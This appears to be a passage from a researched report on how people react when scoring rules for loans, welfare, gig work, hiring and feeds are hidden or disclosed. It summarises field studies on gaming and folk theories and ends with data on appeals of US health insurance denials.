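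In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were a certain kind of person, such as intelligent or a high earner. The researchers randomly varied whether the payment followed a standard rule or an adjusted one, and whether participants could see the rule. Those who could see it got the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders.

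The standard rule for spotting high earners rewarded calls and penalised sent texts. People who knew only that the app was looking for high earners did not, on average, move in the right direction:

| Behaviour, per week | Reward per unit | Change when the rule was secret | Change when the rule was disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.63 cents | −4.7 | +13.7 |
| Texts sent | −0.40 cents | +12.5 | −17.5 |
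| Texts received | +0.07 cents | +17.4 | −6.5 |

None of these changes is statistically significant on its own. At these rates, the changes made by people who saw the rule were worth about 15 cents a week, compared with an average payment of $3.34. The changes made by people who were guessing would have cost them about 7 cents.

Across all the predictions tested, 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the rule was secret, compared with 75.4% when participants could see it. Disclosure therefore helped participants understand which way to change their behavior, but they did not change it very much.

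The researchers judged each rule by how closely its payments matched those they would have made if they had known the truth about each person. For income, the ideal payment rose with reported earnings, up to 1,000 shillings. The table shows the typical error in dollars across all predictions.

| | Rule secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

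Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23% and the adjusted rule's error by about 11%. An organisation that switched from a secret standard rule to a disclosed adjusted rule would see its error rise by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. The adjusted rule's advantage under disclosure is statistically significant across all the predictions together, but not for income alone.

There are two reasons not to carry these percentages over to a real lender. First, phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income between participants, so even the secret rule can have been only slightly better than paying everyone the same amount. Disclosure might do more damage to a rule that predicted well. Second, the researchers deliberately chose predictions for which the two kinds of rule differed. They acknowledge in the 2026 appendix that these predictions may be more sensitive to gaming than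 a random selection, so the adjustment would probably help less in a typical case.

Participants who saw the rule were acting for themselves and could gain a little from it. Making 14 more calls a week doesn't make anyone a higher earner, so they received the extra money for following the formula. In a programme with a fixed budget, that money would come at the expense of people who found the formula harder to follow.

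### Colombia's poverty score after officials saw the formula

In the 1990s the Colombian government began a census of poor households to decide who should receive social benefits, mainly subsidised health insurance. Interviewers went door to door, and a computer program turned the answers about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families qualified for most programmes with a score of 47 or less. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality conducted its own interviews and processed the answers.

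In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the scores of about 18 million people whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, scores began to bunch just below 47, and the number of people dropped sharply just above it. The drop grew in later years.

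Several pieces of evidence point to officials more than to families. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had interviews dated the same day and received the same score of 31. Their records also listed the same schooling, earnings, possessions, supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Neighbours might copy one another's answers, but a supervisor would notice copying on that scale.

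Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people nationwide with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national household survey. Most of the official scores matched those the researchers recalculated from the recorded answers, which suggests that officials usually lowered scores by entering false answers rather than by changing the score directly.

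Officials seem to have lowered scores to win votes. Early on, many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and municipalities held unusually many interviews before the mayoral elections of the mid-1990s. Once residents understood that the score mattered and officials knew how to produce a low score, the surges in interviews stopped and the bunching began. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral races were closer, but only in the six months before an election. It was somewhat smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, who might have noticed cheating.

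Camacho and Conover had no group of municipalities that never received the formula, so the case for blaming the disclosure rests on timing. They did rule out some other explanations. Colombia's 1999 recession could have pushed more families below the line, but they found no drop at 47 when they applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. Municipalities also didn't shift their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods in a way that could explain the drop in the official scores. Residents' growing awareness of the cut-off is harder to separate from officials' knowledge of the formula, because the two came at about the same time.

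By a rough estimate, officials changed the scores of three million people, about a third as many as should have qualified. This cost about 7% of the national health and social security budget.

Whether this hurt the poor depends on whose scores the officials lowered. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 lived on about $49 a month each, compared with $36 for people scoring 25 or less and $682 for people scoring above 75. A family slightly over the line was still very poor, and health insurance might have done it good that the rule would have prevented. But if officials chose people for their political connections, supporters received benefits paid for with money that could have provided more help to families below the line. The data can't show which happened more often.

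For its second census, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Even so, Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating the second census. A family can guess that it should look poorer even when officials don't know the formula.

### Indonesia's question about televisions

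Households can respond to a census even when nobody tells them the formula, because they can guess from the questions what matters. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, studied this in Indonesia, where the government interviews about 25 million households every few years to decide who gets benefits. If owning certain things makes a household less likely to qualify, people may hide them or stop buying them. When England and Scotland taxed houses by their number of windows, owners boarded up windows and went without the daylight.

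In 2015 the government let the researchers add questions to its census. In a randomly chosen half of the 34 provinces, interviewers asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and in the other half they asked about the number of rooms. In a separate random split, they asked about either mobile phone SIM cards or the type of toilet.

The government held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census would determine who received benefits, but it never published the formula. The formula did not use the answers to the new questions, but households could not have known this. They also had reason to expect the new questions to come up again, since most questions reappear from one census to the next.

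About six months later, an ordinary survey with no link to benefits recorded what around 290,000 households said they owned. In provinces where the census had included a question about televisions, the share of households reporting a flat-screen television was 1.7 percentage points lower, a fall of about 15% from the average of 11%. The census questions about SIM cards, rooms and toilets had no detectable effect on what people reported.

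Television sales did not fall in the provinces with the television question, according to figures from a market research firm covering 85% to 90% of the market. Sales would have had to drop by 61% to explain the fall in reported ownership, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the fall in reported ownership was therefore a change in what people told the interviewer. Phone companies' records showed no fall in SIM cards either, though with only 34 provinces those estimates are imprecise.

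People seem to have had some sense of which possession was worth hiding. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that, if the formula had counted televisions, leaving one out would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by about 12 percentage points. The gain from misreporting the other items would have been 3.5 to 7 points. A television is also a visible sign of wealth that a family can cover with a cloth, whereas an interviewer walking through the house will see the rooms and the toilet.

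The effect had disappeared by the following year's survey. The fall in reported ownership is also no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes unless the analysis adjusts for differences between provinces before the experiment. Only about 40% of households had been through the census, so the questions must have affected either those households strongly or others who heard about them from neighbours.

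The households gained nothing by hiding their televisions from the survey, because it had no bearing on benefits. The government lost some accuracy in a survey that it uses to measure poverty. But families did not go without a television, a phone or a proper toilet to look poorer, the response that would have hurt them most.

The researchers suggest that a complicated, secret formula may be why. Indonesia's formula used 34 characteristics of a home and its contents, so no single purchase obviously ruled a family out. A simple published rule, such as giving money to everyone with a thatched roof, might lead a family to put off replacing the roof.

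### Rules that reward a real change

The organisations in all three countries wanted to know what people were already like. The Kenyan app was meant to identify high earners, and the two governments were trying to identify the poor. Any change people made to influence the result could only make it less accurate.

Lending is partly different because a lender benefits when an applicant becomes a better risk. The lender gains a safer borrower if the applicant in the invented example pays off her debt, but gains nothing if she only moves it into her brother's name.

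A lender could find out which response is more common by disclosing its full rule to a random half of refused applicants and later comparing borrowers who reached the same score. If applicants who reached 20 points after seeing the rule repaid as reliably as people who had 20 points without seeing it, their improvements were probably real. If they defaulted more, some of the points probably came from gaming. This comparison was not possible in the three field studies because none followed people after a refusal.

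The adjusted rule could work against applicants who make real changes. Björkegren and colleagues leave out behaviours that affect the outcome being predicted, so their method treats every response as a distortion. Suppose the invented lender finds that some applicants hide debts with relatives, and cuts the penalty for debts from three points per $10,000 to one point. An applicant who repays $15,000 would then gain 1.5 points instead of 4.5. The lender would do better to check whether the debt has really been repaid, because that makes hiding it harder without reducing the reward for repaying it.

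## How workers, job seekers and creators act when they get no reasons

When an organisation hides its scoring formula and gives no reasons for its scores, the people it scores have to guess what counts. Researchers call these guesses folk theories, meaning people's informal accounts of how an opaque system works, which they use to decide what to do. The Kenyan app users who had to guess the rule mostly changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, but only a small bonus was at stake, whereas freelancers, job applicants and people who make videos for a living may have their income at stake.

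### A rating with a hidden formula

In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) describes a large online platform where clients hire freelancers. Clients used to score each finished project, and higher-value projects counted for more. Nearly all freelancers ended up with close to five stars, so clients could not use the rating to choose between them. The platform then replaced the rating with an algorithmic score and did not disclose its criteria.

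Rahman registered as a user and observed the platform for more than three years. He also interviewed freelancers and clients, and read the company's communications and the discussion forums. His later book, *Inside the Invisible Cage*, draws on 118 interviews, according to a review by Katalinić (2025).

Far fewer freelancers got top scores under the new system, according to *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, a blog post about the study. When a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some stayed the same, and some fell even though the freelancer could find nothing wrong with the work. The platform gave freelancers no way to appeal or ask for more information. Rahman's summary on the Marxist Sociology Blog, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), quotes a top-rated freelancer who compared the score to a class grade based on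 unknown criteria and asked "how are you supposed to improve?"

Freelancers reacted in two main ways. Some changed how they worked to see what would raise the score. Others did less on the platform, for example by moving clients off it as soon as they could, so that fewer projects would count toward the score.

How a freelancer responded depended on how highly she was rated, how much she relied on the platform for income and whether her score had dropped. Highly rated freelancers who relied on the platform tended to experiment after a recent drop. Those without a recent drop limited their activity to protect their score.

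According to the Marxist Sociology Blog summary, freelancers who relied on the platform and had seen their scores fall tried to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, which could get their accounts suspended. Those who did not rely on it looked for other sources of work, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients. The platform earned nothing on work that moved elsewhere.

Rahman was surprised that the most experienced and successful freelancers understood the algorithm no better than anyone else. Those who thought they had worked it out could rarely confirm it, because the algorithm had since changed or other freelancers had seen it behave differently. Freelancers kept acting on the score without being able to check whether their actions affected it, which Rahman (2019) calls "superstitious reactivity" in *Invisible cages*, the dissertation that preceded the article.

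To see how such superstitions can take hold, suppose a freelancer's score each month is equally likely to be 88, 90 or 92, whatever she does.

| Score this month | Chance of a higher score next month | Chance of the same score | Chance of a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 | none |
| 90 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| 92 | none | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |

A tactic that has no effect will seem to work two times out of three if she tries it whenever she is at 88, and to backfire two times out of three if she tries it at 92. Real scores carry over from one month to the next, so they would vary less, but they would still tend to move back towards the average. This would also reinforce the choices freelancers had already made, because those who experiment after a drop would see recoveries, while those who try something new when their scores are high would see losses and learn not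 to experiment.

Rahman's evidence is strong on what freelancers did and how they explained it, but it can't show whether experimenting helped them, because they didn't know.

### Starting without a score

New freelancers have a different problem, because they have no score to protect. Bellesia, Mattarelli and Bertolotti (2022), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, interviewed 66 freelancers from a platform they call GigStars, for about 75 minutes each. The platform gave freelancers a percentage score based partly on two client ratings, a public one in stars and a private one, from one to ten, for whether the client would recommend the freelancer. Freelancers saw only the stars. GigStars also disclosed that having several long contracts open at once and finishing jobs without receiving feedback lowered the score, but not by how much.

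Newcomers' scores did not appear until they had at least six completed and reviewed jobs, and few clients would hire anyone without reviews. Freelancers got past this by charging very little. One designer took jobs for "a couple of dollars", and a translator described more or less giving away work in return for five-star reviews. A software developer said it took almost two years for the profile to bring in work.

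This strategy evidently worked for some people, since 31 of the 66 interviewees had scores of 100% and another 19 had more than 90%. But the researchers recruited people who were active on the platform, and 54 had been there for more than a year. Anyone who worked for very little, got one bad review and gave up would not be in the sample. The interviews show that underpricing can lead to a good score, but not how often it does.

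A newcomer also needs other support, such as savings or a partner who pays the rent, to work for a couple of dollars and treat six cheap jobs as an investment. A better designer who needs this month's earnings to live on can't do that.

Rewording a profile is much less risky. One interviewee, Heather, described helping her friend Rita replace a general job title with one naming a scarce skill in promoting phone apps. Rita began to get many more invitations. She also rose from fifth to third in a list of such specialists on GigStars the day after another change of title. This is a single case, and her rank could have changed because somebody else's did. But Rita could see a result within a day without risking her score, which Rahman's freelancers could not hope for from their experiments.

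Freelancers with an established score raised their prices but still felt they had to maintain the score. Freelancers at the maximum score of 100% can lose but not gain from experiments that affect only their score, so it would have been sensible for the 31 interviewees at 100% to limit their activity.

Workers can also make experiments less risky by depending less on any one platform. Karlsson, in *Here, There, or Everywhere*, found that creative freelancers in Sweden combined several platforms with income from outside them, partly to cope with algorithms that kept changing. A drop on one site then does less damage. Workers who depend on their score for a living have the most reason to investigate it and the most to lose from a wrong guess, but Rahman found that many of them experimented anyway once their score had fallen.

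### Drivers and couriers who know part of the rule

Ride-hailing drivers often know how their rating works but not how the company uses it. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) compares a ride-hailing company and a freelancing platform, given the pseudonyms RideHail and FindWork. Cameron drove for RideHail as part of a three-year study and conducted 107 interviews with 63 drivers. Rahman interviewed 59 freelancers and 18 customers on FindWork. The platform also supplied messages that freelancers and customers exchanged on 200 projects.

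A driver's rating was the average from her past 500 rides. Software assigned rides using that rating, distance, and the driver's record of accepting and cancelling rides, but drivers could not see this process. Drivers could decline or cancel a ride, but the company penalised both. It also warned that it might remove drivers whose rating fell below a threshold.

Ride-hailing drivers turned passengers away to protect their ratings. One said, "I never start the trip for a passenger with a bad attitude", because it meant a bad rating. For most drivers, this probably helped their mood more than their rating. In an average of 500 rides, one star instead of five lowers the rating by only 0.008. Cancelling could also count against drivers, who could not see how the software weighed cancellations against low ratings. A driver close to the removal threshold might still be right to cancel.

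FindWork's freelancers had more reason to be choosy. Their public rating was the average over the past six months, and a freelancer might finish only a few projects in that time. If she has four ratings, a one-star rating in place of a five-star one lowers her average by a whole point.

Cameron and Rahman found that workers had the most freedom to act before a job began, when the customer could not yet rate them, and the least after it ended. Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022) gives examples from each stage. Before a job, some drivers and freelancers contacted customers to gauge their attitude, and some freelancers demanded five stars as a condition of starting. During the job, freelancers offered discounts for a high rating, or abandoned a project that was going badly and gave up the pay to avoid being rated. Afterwards, workers could dispute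 the rating with the platform, but this rarely worked.

Some freelancers asked a satisfied customer to split one project into several contracts, which raises their average rating. A freelancer with one 5 and one 3, for example, has a rating of 4. If the happy customer had split the work into three contracts and rated each a 5, her rating would be 4.5. The tactic relies on her knowing that the platform averages ratings by project. This is gaming the rating, since her work is no better.

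Other workers have gamed the software that hands out jobs. Cameron and Rahman cite reports of delivery drivers who hung their phones in trees near a depot so the app would place them closer to it, and of drivers who raised their acceptance rate by paying friends and relatives to request rides from them. They also cite a study describing drivers who qualified for guaranteed hourly pay by parking where the app could find them but was unlikely to send them a passenger. These tactics also relied on a part of the rule that workers knew or could infer from results they saw within hours.

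Workers trade tips about the parts they don't know. Bellesia and colleagues note that people pick up some knowledge of the algorithms from forums and online communities. Workers can soon confirm or discard a tip about something everyone can check, such as where the app stops finding them. Tips about a hidden score are much harder to settle, because two freelancers who disagree may both be accurately reporting what happened to them.

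Workers also obey rules that may not exist. Bellesia and colleagues describe earlier research on Upwork, a large freelancing site, in which freelancers added free services to avoid bad ratings and stayed away from words they thought might get them suspended. Mary, a virtual assistant they interviewed themselves, was afraid of losing her account, so she reported a client who wanted to take the work off the platform. The client ended the contract and did not pay her. She kept her account but couldn't know whether it had ever been in danger, just as freelancers who avoid a word can't learn from staying on the site whether it was forbidden.

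### Applicants who know only that an AI will judge them

Most job seekers get far less practice than a driver who checks her rating after every ride. They may apply to an employer once and hear little or nothing back. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 people in all, on what people in that position do when they learn that an AI will assess them.

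In one study, 1,138 people completed two surveys at least four days apart. The first asked how they approach tasks, for instance whether they work things out logically. One group had to imagine that an AI would assess them, another that a person would, and a third simply described themselves.

| Who would assess the answers | Average score for an analytical approach, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.42 |
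| A person | 5.60 |
| An AI | 5.85 |

People described themselves as more analytical whether the assessor was a human or an AI, but the increase was more than twice as large with the AI. In the second survey, people who had switched from a human assessor to an AI described themselves as more analytical than before, and people who had switched from an AI to a human described themselves as less analytical.

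Goergen and colleagues calculate how this might affect hiring. If an employer hired everyone who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job only when an AI assessed them. But the cut-off of 6 was just an example, and some people would cross any cut-off between two surveys because their answers vary. The 27% is better read as a sign that the shift is large enough to matter than as an estimate for real employers.

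Claiming to be analytical is easy in an imagined application, so other studies used selections with real consequences. In one, 1,789 people ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The ranking determined whether they would enter an exclusive pool of research participants. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they are the top four and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The typical sum was 16 for people who believed an algorithm would judge them and 18 for those who expected a person to.

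The effect also appeared among real freelancers. The researchers advertised two identical event-planning jobs on Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human assessor. On a scale from intuitive to analytical, the 148 applicants to the first rated themselves 4.41 and the 130 applicants to the second rated themselves 4.02. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment and the difference was only just significant.

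The cause seems to be a lay belief that an AI gives more weight to analytical qualities than a person would. Participants who were asked to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong ranked the attributes much as people with a human assessor did. In a further experiment, participants who read a few sentences saying it was a mistake to think an algorithm could not deal with emotions and intuition presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people with a human assessor.

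In a study with a representative American sample, the shift did not clearly depend on people's AI literacy, their attitudes to AI or their experience of applying for jobs. Only age had a clear effect, and the shift was stronger among younger people. Like the top freelancers in Rahman's study, the participants who knew most about such systems had no special insight into this one.

Nobody measured whether the strategy helped. An applicant for a job as an event planner or a social worker who plays down her intuition may be hiding a quality the employer wants. The folk theory may also be out of date, since current AI systems can assess tone and emotion as well as logic.

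Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City now require some organisations to tell people that they use AI to assess them. A notice with no further detail leaves applicants in much the same position as the participants in these experiments, who knew that an AI would judge them but not on what. In an article for managers, Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse (2025) advise employers to tell applicants what the AI evaluates. That would correct the wrong guesses, though people who know a rule can also game it, as the previous section showed. Employers could also involve a person. In one experiment, people who read that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision shifted about half as far as those who expected only an AI.

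These studies drew participants' attention to who or what was assessing them, and real applicants may think about this less. A recruitment software company gave 1,421 people its game-based test without telling them whether an algorithm or a person was assessing them, then immediately asked which they thought it was. Most suspected an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected it, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for about 1% of the variation in reported adjustment.

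### Rewriting the CV

Goergen and colleagues cite accounts of job seekers who take classes on getting past AI hiring filters or edit their applications to "beat the bots". Using an employer's term for a skill the applicant really has is harmless, and may help a recruiter as much as the software. Some applicants, however, try to mislead the software about what they can do. Research on faking in job applications, which Goergen and colleagues also cite, links this kind of gaming to worse job performance.

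Accounts like these show what people try but not whether it gets them interviews, and an applicant will find this very hard to learn for herself. Suppose her old CV wins an interview 5% of the time and a new version 8% of the time, which would be a big improvement. If she sends 50 applications with each, the old version will bring 2.5 interviews on average and the new one 4. But about one time in three, the old version will do at least as well as the new one by chance.

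In practice she won't run even this test. She will send the old CV for a while, get no interviews, rewrite it and carry on. If she then gets an interview, she will credit the rewrite, although the job market may have picked up or the later jobs may have suited her better. Repeated applications do improve her chances, simply because each one is another draw. If each application has a 5% chance of leading to an interview and employers decide independently, fifty applications give her a 92% chance of at least one. If many employers use the same screening software, their decisions won't be independent, and the fiftieth application may add very little.

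### Theories about feeds and meters

*I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) reports that most Facebook users at one point did not know the site filtered their friends' posts. Some were surprised or angry when researchers showed them the posts it had hidden. Later research found that many users had developed folk theories about how the feed worked and made concrete plans based on them. When researchers redesigned the feed to show more of how it worked, users came up with several theories and compared them.

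A folk theory can seem right to the people who hold it even when it is wrong. Springer and Whittaker cite an experiment in which people rated a system's output as moderately accurate although it was random. In another, people were more satisfied with their newsfeed when researchers gave them controls that did nothing. A creator who feels more in control after changing her posting times or titles may likewise have gained no actual control.

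Their own study looked at what happens when people who have a theory about a system see how it works. They built the E-meter, a web page where people wrote about an emotional experience while a dial showed how positive the software rated the writing. The software added up weights for 600 words, derived from 6,249 diary-like entries that other people had rated for mood. It was fairly crude, with an average error of about 16 points out of 100.

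One version of the page showed only the dial. The other also coloured each word green, orange or red according to its weight, which showed nearly all of how the software worked. Springer and Whittaker first interviewed 12 students as they used it. Some who had seen only the dial were baffled, and one wondered whether it was reacting to tone or moving at random. The coloured words cleared this up for several of them. One worked out that the software had rated "my best friend getting arrested" as partly positive because of the words "best friend".

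The colours had the opposite effect on another student, who had assumed that the software labelled words as positive or negative and took a ratio. After seeing the colours, the student said, "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart". The theory was close to the truth, but the way the software had judged particular words unsettled the student.

An online experiment with 41 people tested the pattern. Participants rated how positive their own writing was, how positive the E-meter had rated it, and how accurate they found the meter. The difference between the first two ratings measured how far the meter's rating was from what they expected. The table applies the researchers' fitted equation to differences of several sizes, with higher numbers meaning that people found the meter more accurate.

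| Difference between own rating and the meter's | Dial only | Dial and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

People who agreed with the meter's reading thought less of the meter if they could see its workings, because they noticed its mistakes. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw the software count "thrilled" as very positive. People who disagreed with the reading thought better of the meter if they could see its workings, because they could tell that it was at least designed to do what was claimed. The study had only 41 participants, so the numbers are rough, and nobody's loan, job or audience depended on the result.

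The study measured opinions, not success, so we can't know from it whether the unsettled people would have acted less well. One worry is that a creator with a nearly correct theory of what a site promotes might drop it after seeing a few odd details, and lose a strategy that was working. But the dummy newsfeed controls show that her confidence in a strategy is a bad guide to whether it works. A better experiment would give people a goal, such as moving the dial to a set point, and compare how often they reached it with and without the coloured words. People would probably take to the task, since 17 of the 41 in the online study said they had changed their writing to influence the meter.

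Some online sellers and creators buy the signals an algorithm uses instead of trying to work out how it judges them. Rahman mentions sellers who pay customers for good reviews and YouTube creators who pay outside firms to inflate their view counts. A site that finds out has a strong reason to change its rules, which would leave honest creators with an outdated understanding of how they are judged.

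### Testing together

A group of users can sometimes work out whether a bad result came from bad luck, a user's mistake or a fault in the system, but a lone user usually can't. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) examined four cases in which people on Twitter investigated an algorithm together. They collected 17,984 tweets, coded 1,800 by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

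The best-known case began on 18 September 2020, when a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted about how Twitter previewed a photo of himself and a Black colleague. Twitter cropped large photos automatically, and the preview always showed Madland's face, even when he swapped the two faces. Others ran a cleaner test. They put Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a tall image, with enough white space between them that the preview had room for only one, and then reversed the order. The preview showed McConnell both times.

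The testers ran a proper experiment, changing one thing at a time, and anyone could repeat it for free. By 1 October Twitter had explained what kind of algorithm it was using and apologised. In May 2021 it stopped using the algorithm to crop images. It also published the code and ran a public competition to find further biases.

In another case, Apple Card customers reported that the card often gave husbands much higher credit limits than their wives. A woman who sees only her own limit can't tell whether it is low, but she can compare it with her husband's, and when thousands of couples talk in public, they can see whether theirs is an isolated case. Spouses may have different incomes and credit histories, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives people a reason to question their limits that they wouldn't have had alone.

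Li and colleagues sorted the tweets by what they contributed. Some proposed an explanation or supplied evidence for or against one. Others put the problem in a wider context, spread the word, or expressed outrage. The researchers conclude that spreading the word and expressing outrage were especially important for getting a response from companies and authorities. At least three of the four cases led to some kind of change, but the researchers chose cases that had drawn a lot of attention. A group that tests carefully but attracts no audience may not achieve any change. YouTube creators who suspected that the site was withholding advertising money from videos on LGBTQ subjects turned to Twitter only after the company had failed to answer them.

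These investigations mostly got the system changed for everybody, which for many people may be worth more than what a freelancer gains by learning how to raise her own score. But this kind of success depends on conditions that workers and job seekers rarely have. Each test of the cropping tool was free, took seconds and gave a result anyone could see. A freelancer who tests her score has to risk a real project, then wait weeks for a number that may have changed for other reasons.

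Pooling results would still reduce the noise. In the CV example, suppose 100 job seekers each sent ten applications with the old kind of CV and ten with the new kind, to similar jobs. On average, the old version would get about 50 interviews and the new one 80, and the old one would do as well or better less than 1% of the time. The group would have to decide by chance which employer got which version, and everyone would have to report the applications that didn't lead to an interview. Forums tend to lack those reports, since people who got an interview are more likely to post about what they changed.

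## Who contests an automated decision, and what helps them succeed

Twitter users got the photo-cropping tool withdrawn by testing it and showing that it was faulty. Someone who thinks an organisation has wrongly refused her a loan, a benefit or a medical treatment must also show a fault, but she has to find it in her own case, usually alone and before a deadline.

### What a person needs to know to contest a decision

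Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that contesting a past decision starts from a different assumption than seeking recourse, which aims to change the next decision. An applicant who follows a suggested plan for getting a loan assumes the refusal was sound, while one who contests the refusal suspects a mistake, which the lender may prefer that she not find.

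Huang and Grote consider a decision contestable when the person it affects has been given information that supports a demand to reverse it. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, so that somebody has to review the decision, even if it doesn't prove her case.

Suppose the invented lender's file says that the applicant owes $20,000, but she has repaid $15,000 of that. To get the refusal corrected, she needs four pieces of information:

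| Information | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| The data used: income of $40,000, debts of $20,000, three years in the job | See that the repaid loan is still on file |
| The rule applied: the points formula and the pass mark of 20 | Show that the correct debt figure gives her 20.5 points |
| The person responsible | Send proof of repayment to someone who can reverse the refusal |
| The deadline | Send it in time |

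A plan for self-improvement contains none of this, though it may happen to expose the error. If the lender writes "Had you owed about $6,700, we would have approved the loan", the applicant will notice that she owes only $5,000. If the lender mentions income instead, she won't learn that its record of her debt is wrong. Huang and Grote describe a similar mortgage refusal and conclude that the bank would do better to show applicants the data it holds and ask whether it is correct.

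Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing discrimination, but the ones that do this differ from the ones that help with recourse. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" is useless as advice but strong grounds for a complaint. Recourse software that leaves out fixed traits therefore leaves out this evidence. Asemota and Hooker's longitudinal program, for example, never suggested changing a Black woman's race, although the model still used what it had learned about race.

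Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. An employer's software might reject a Black woman and still have rejected her as a white woman or a Black man, but have accepted her as a white man. Testing one trait at a time would miss this. If each trait has two possible values, testing every combination takes 3 counterfactuals for two traits, 7 for three and 31 for five. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also leave out the damaging ones.

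Huang and Grote therefore propose letting decision subjects put their own what-if questions to the model, but only a limited number, because unlimited questions could reveal the model or other people's data. They also suggest case workers, since people may not know what to ask. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain little iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. He can contest the prediction only if he knows that it was based on his diet and that thalassemia affects iron levels. Nobody has yet tested whether the questions or the case workers would lead to more successful challenges.

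Interviews give some idea of what people would ask about an automated system. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 24 people recruited from a job agency and an apartment complex that mainly houses retirees. Each participant considered either software that predicts someone's chances of employment or a health-monitoring wristband for older people in care. They could question a researcher about the system before deciding whether it should be adopted.

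Participants who thought the risks were high wanted to know the intentions behind the system, while those who thought the risks were low asked more about how it worked. The answers made them more confident in their decisions. But some had trouble judging whether they had understood, and some tried to have someone else do the understanding for them, which supports the idea of providing case workers.

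These participants judged a system in general, and none had a decision to contest. The doctors and teachers Mansi and colleagues interviewed came closer to having one when they described acting outside the system. They most often linked such actions to information about getting help.

### How often people appeal and win

The best figures on appeals come from US health insurers, which must report them to the government. Insurers don't report which denials involved software, so the figures show how people respond to denials in general, but not whether they contest automated ones more often or more successfully.

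KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed two sets of these reports. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy for themselves on the government's website, and counts bills that insurers refused to pay after treatment by a provider in the plan's network. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans for people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans, and counts requests for approval before treatment.

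| | Marketplace plans, after treatment | Medicare Advantage, before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in 2024 | 85 million | 4.1 million |
| Share appealed | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that changed the decision | about a third | 80.7% |
| Changed decisions per 1,000 denials | 1 | 93 |

The Medicare Advantage figures include partial denials and partial reversals, such as when an insurer first allows 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions and later approves 12. The marketplace figures may make patients look more passive than they are, because some of the 85 million denials ended in payment after the doctor filed a new claim.

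The 80.7% covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show how many denials were wrong overall. Of every 1,000 denials, 93 were changed on appeal, 22 were upheld and 885 were never appealed. The unappealed denials could be mostly mistakes or mostly sound, and people may appeal mainly when they have a strong case. That would fit the 2022 figures from traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Patients or providers appealed 1.5% of denied requests for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. Marketplace plans don't fit this pattern, because appeals there are both rare and mostly unsuccessful.

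KFF notes that an appeal may succeed because the first request lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment, rather than because the insurer misjudged it. In such cases, the most useful thing an insurer can tell a patient is which document is missing.

Newer figures suggest that the appeal procedure matters. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in marketplace plans. The 67% covers fewer insurers than the previous year's 80.7% and excludes urgent requests, so the difference doesn't show that success fell.

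In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this may lead insurers to review first appeals more carefully. Marketplace patients have to request an outside review themselves, and did so for only about 4% of upheld denials in 2024. In a 2023 KFF survey, 34% of marketplace enrollees knew they had a right to outside review, compared with 58% of people on Medicare. When review is automatic, patients don't need to know about the right, meet another deadline or find the energy for a second appeal.

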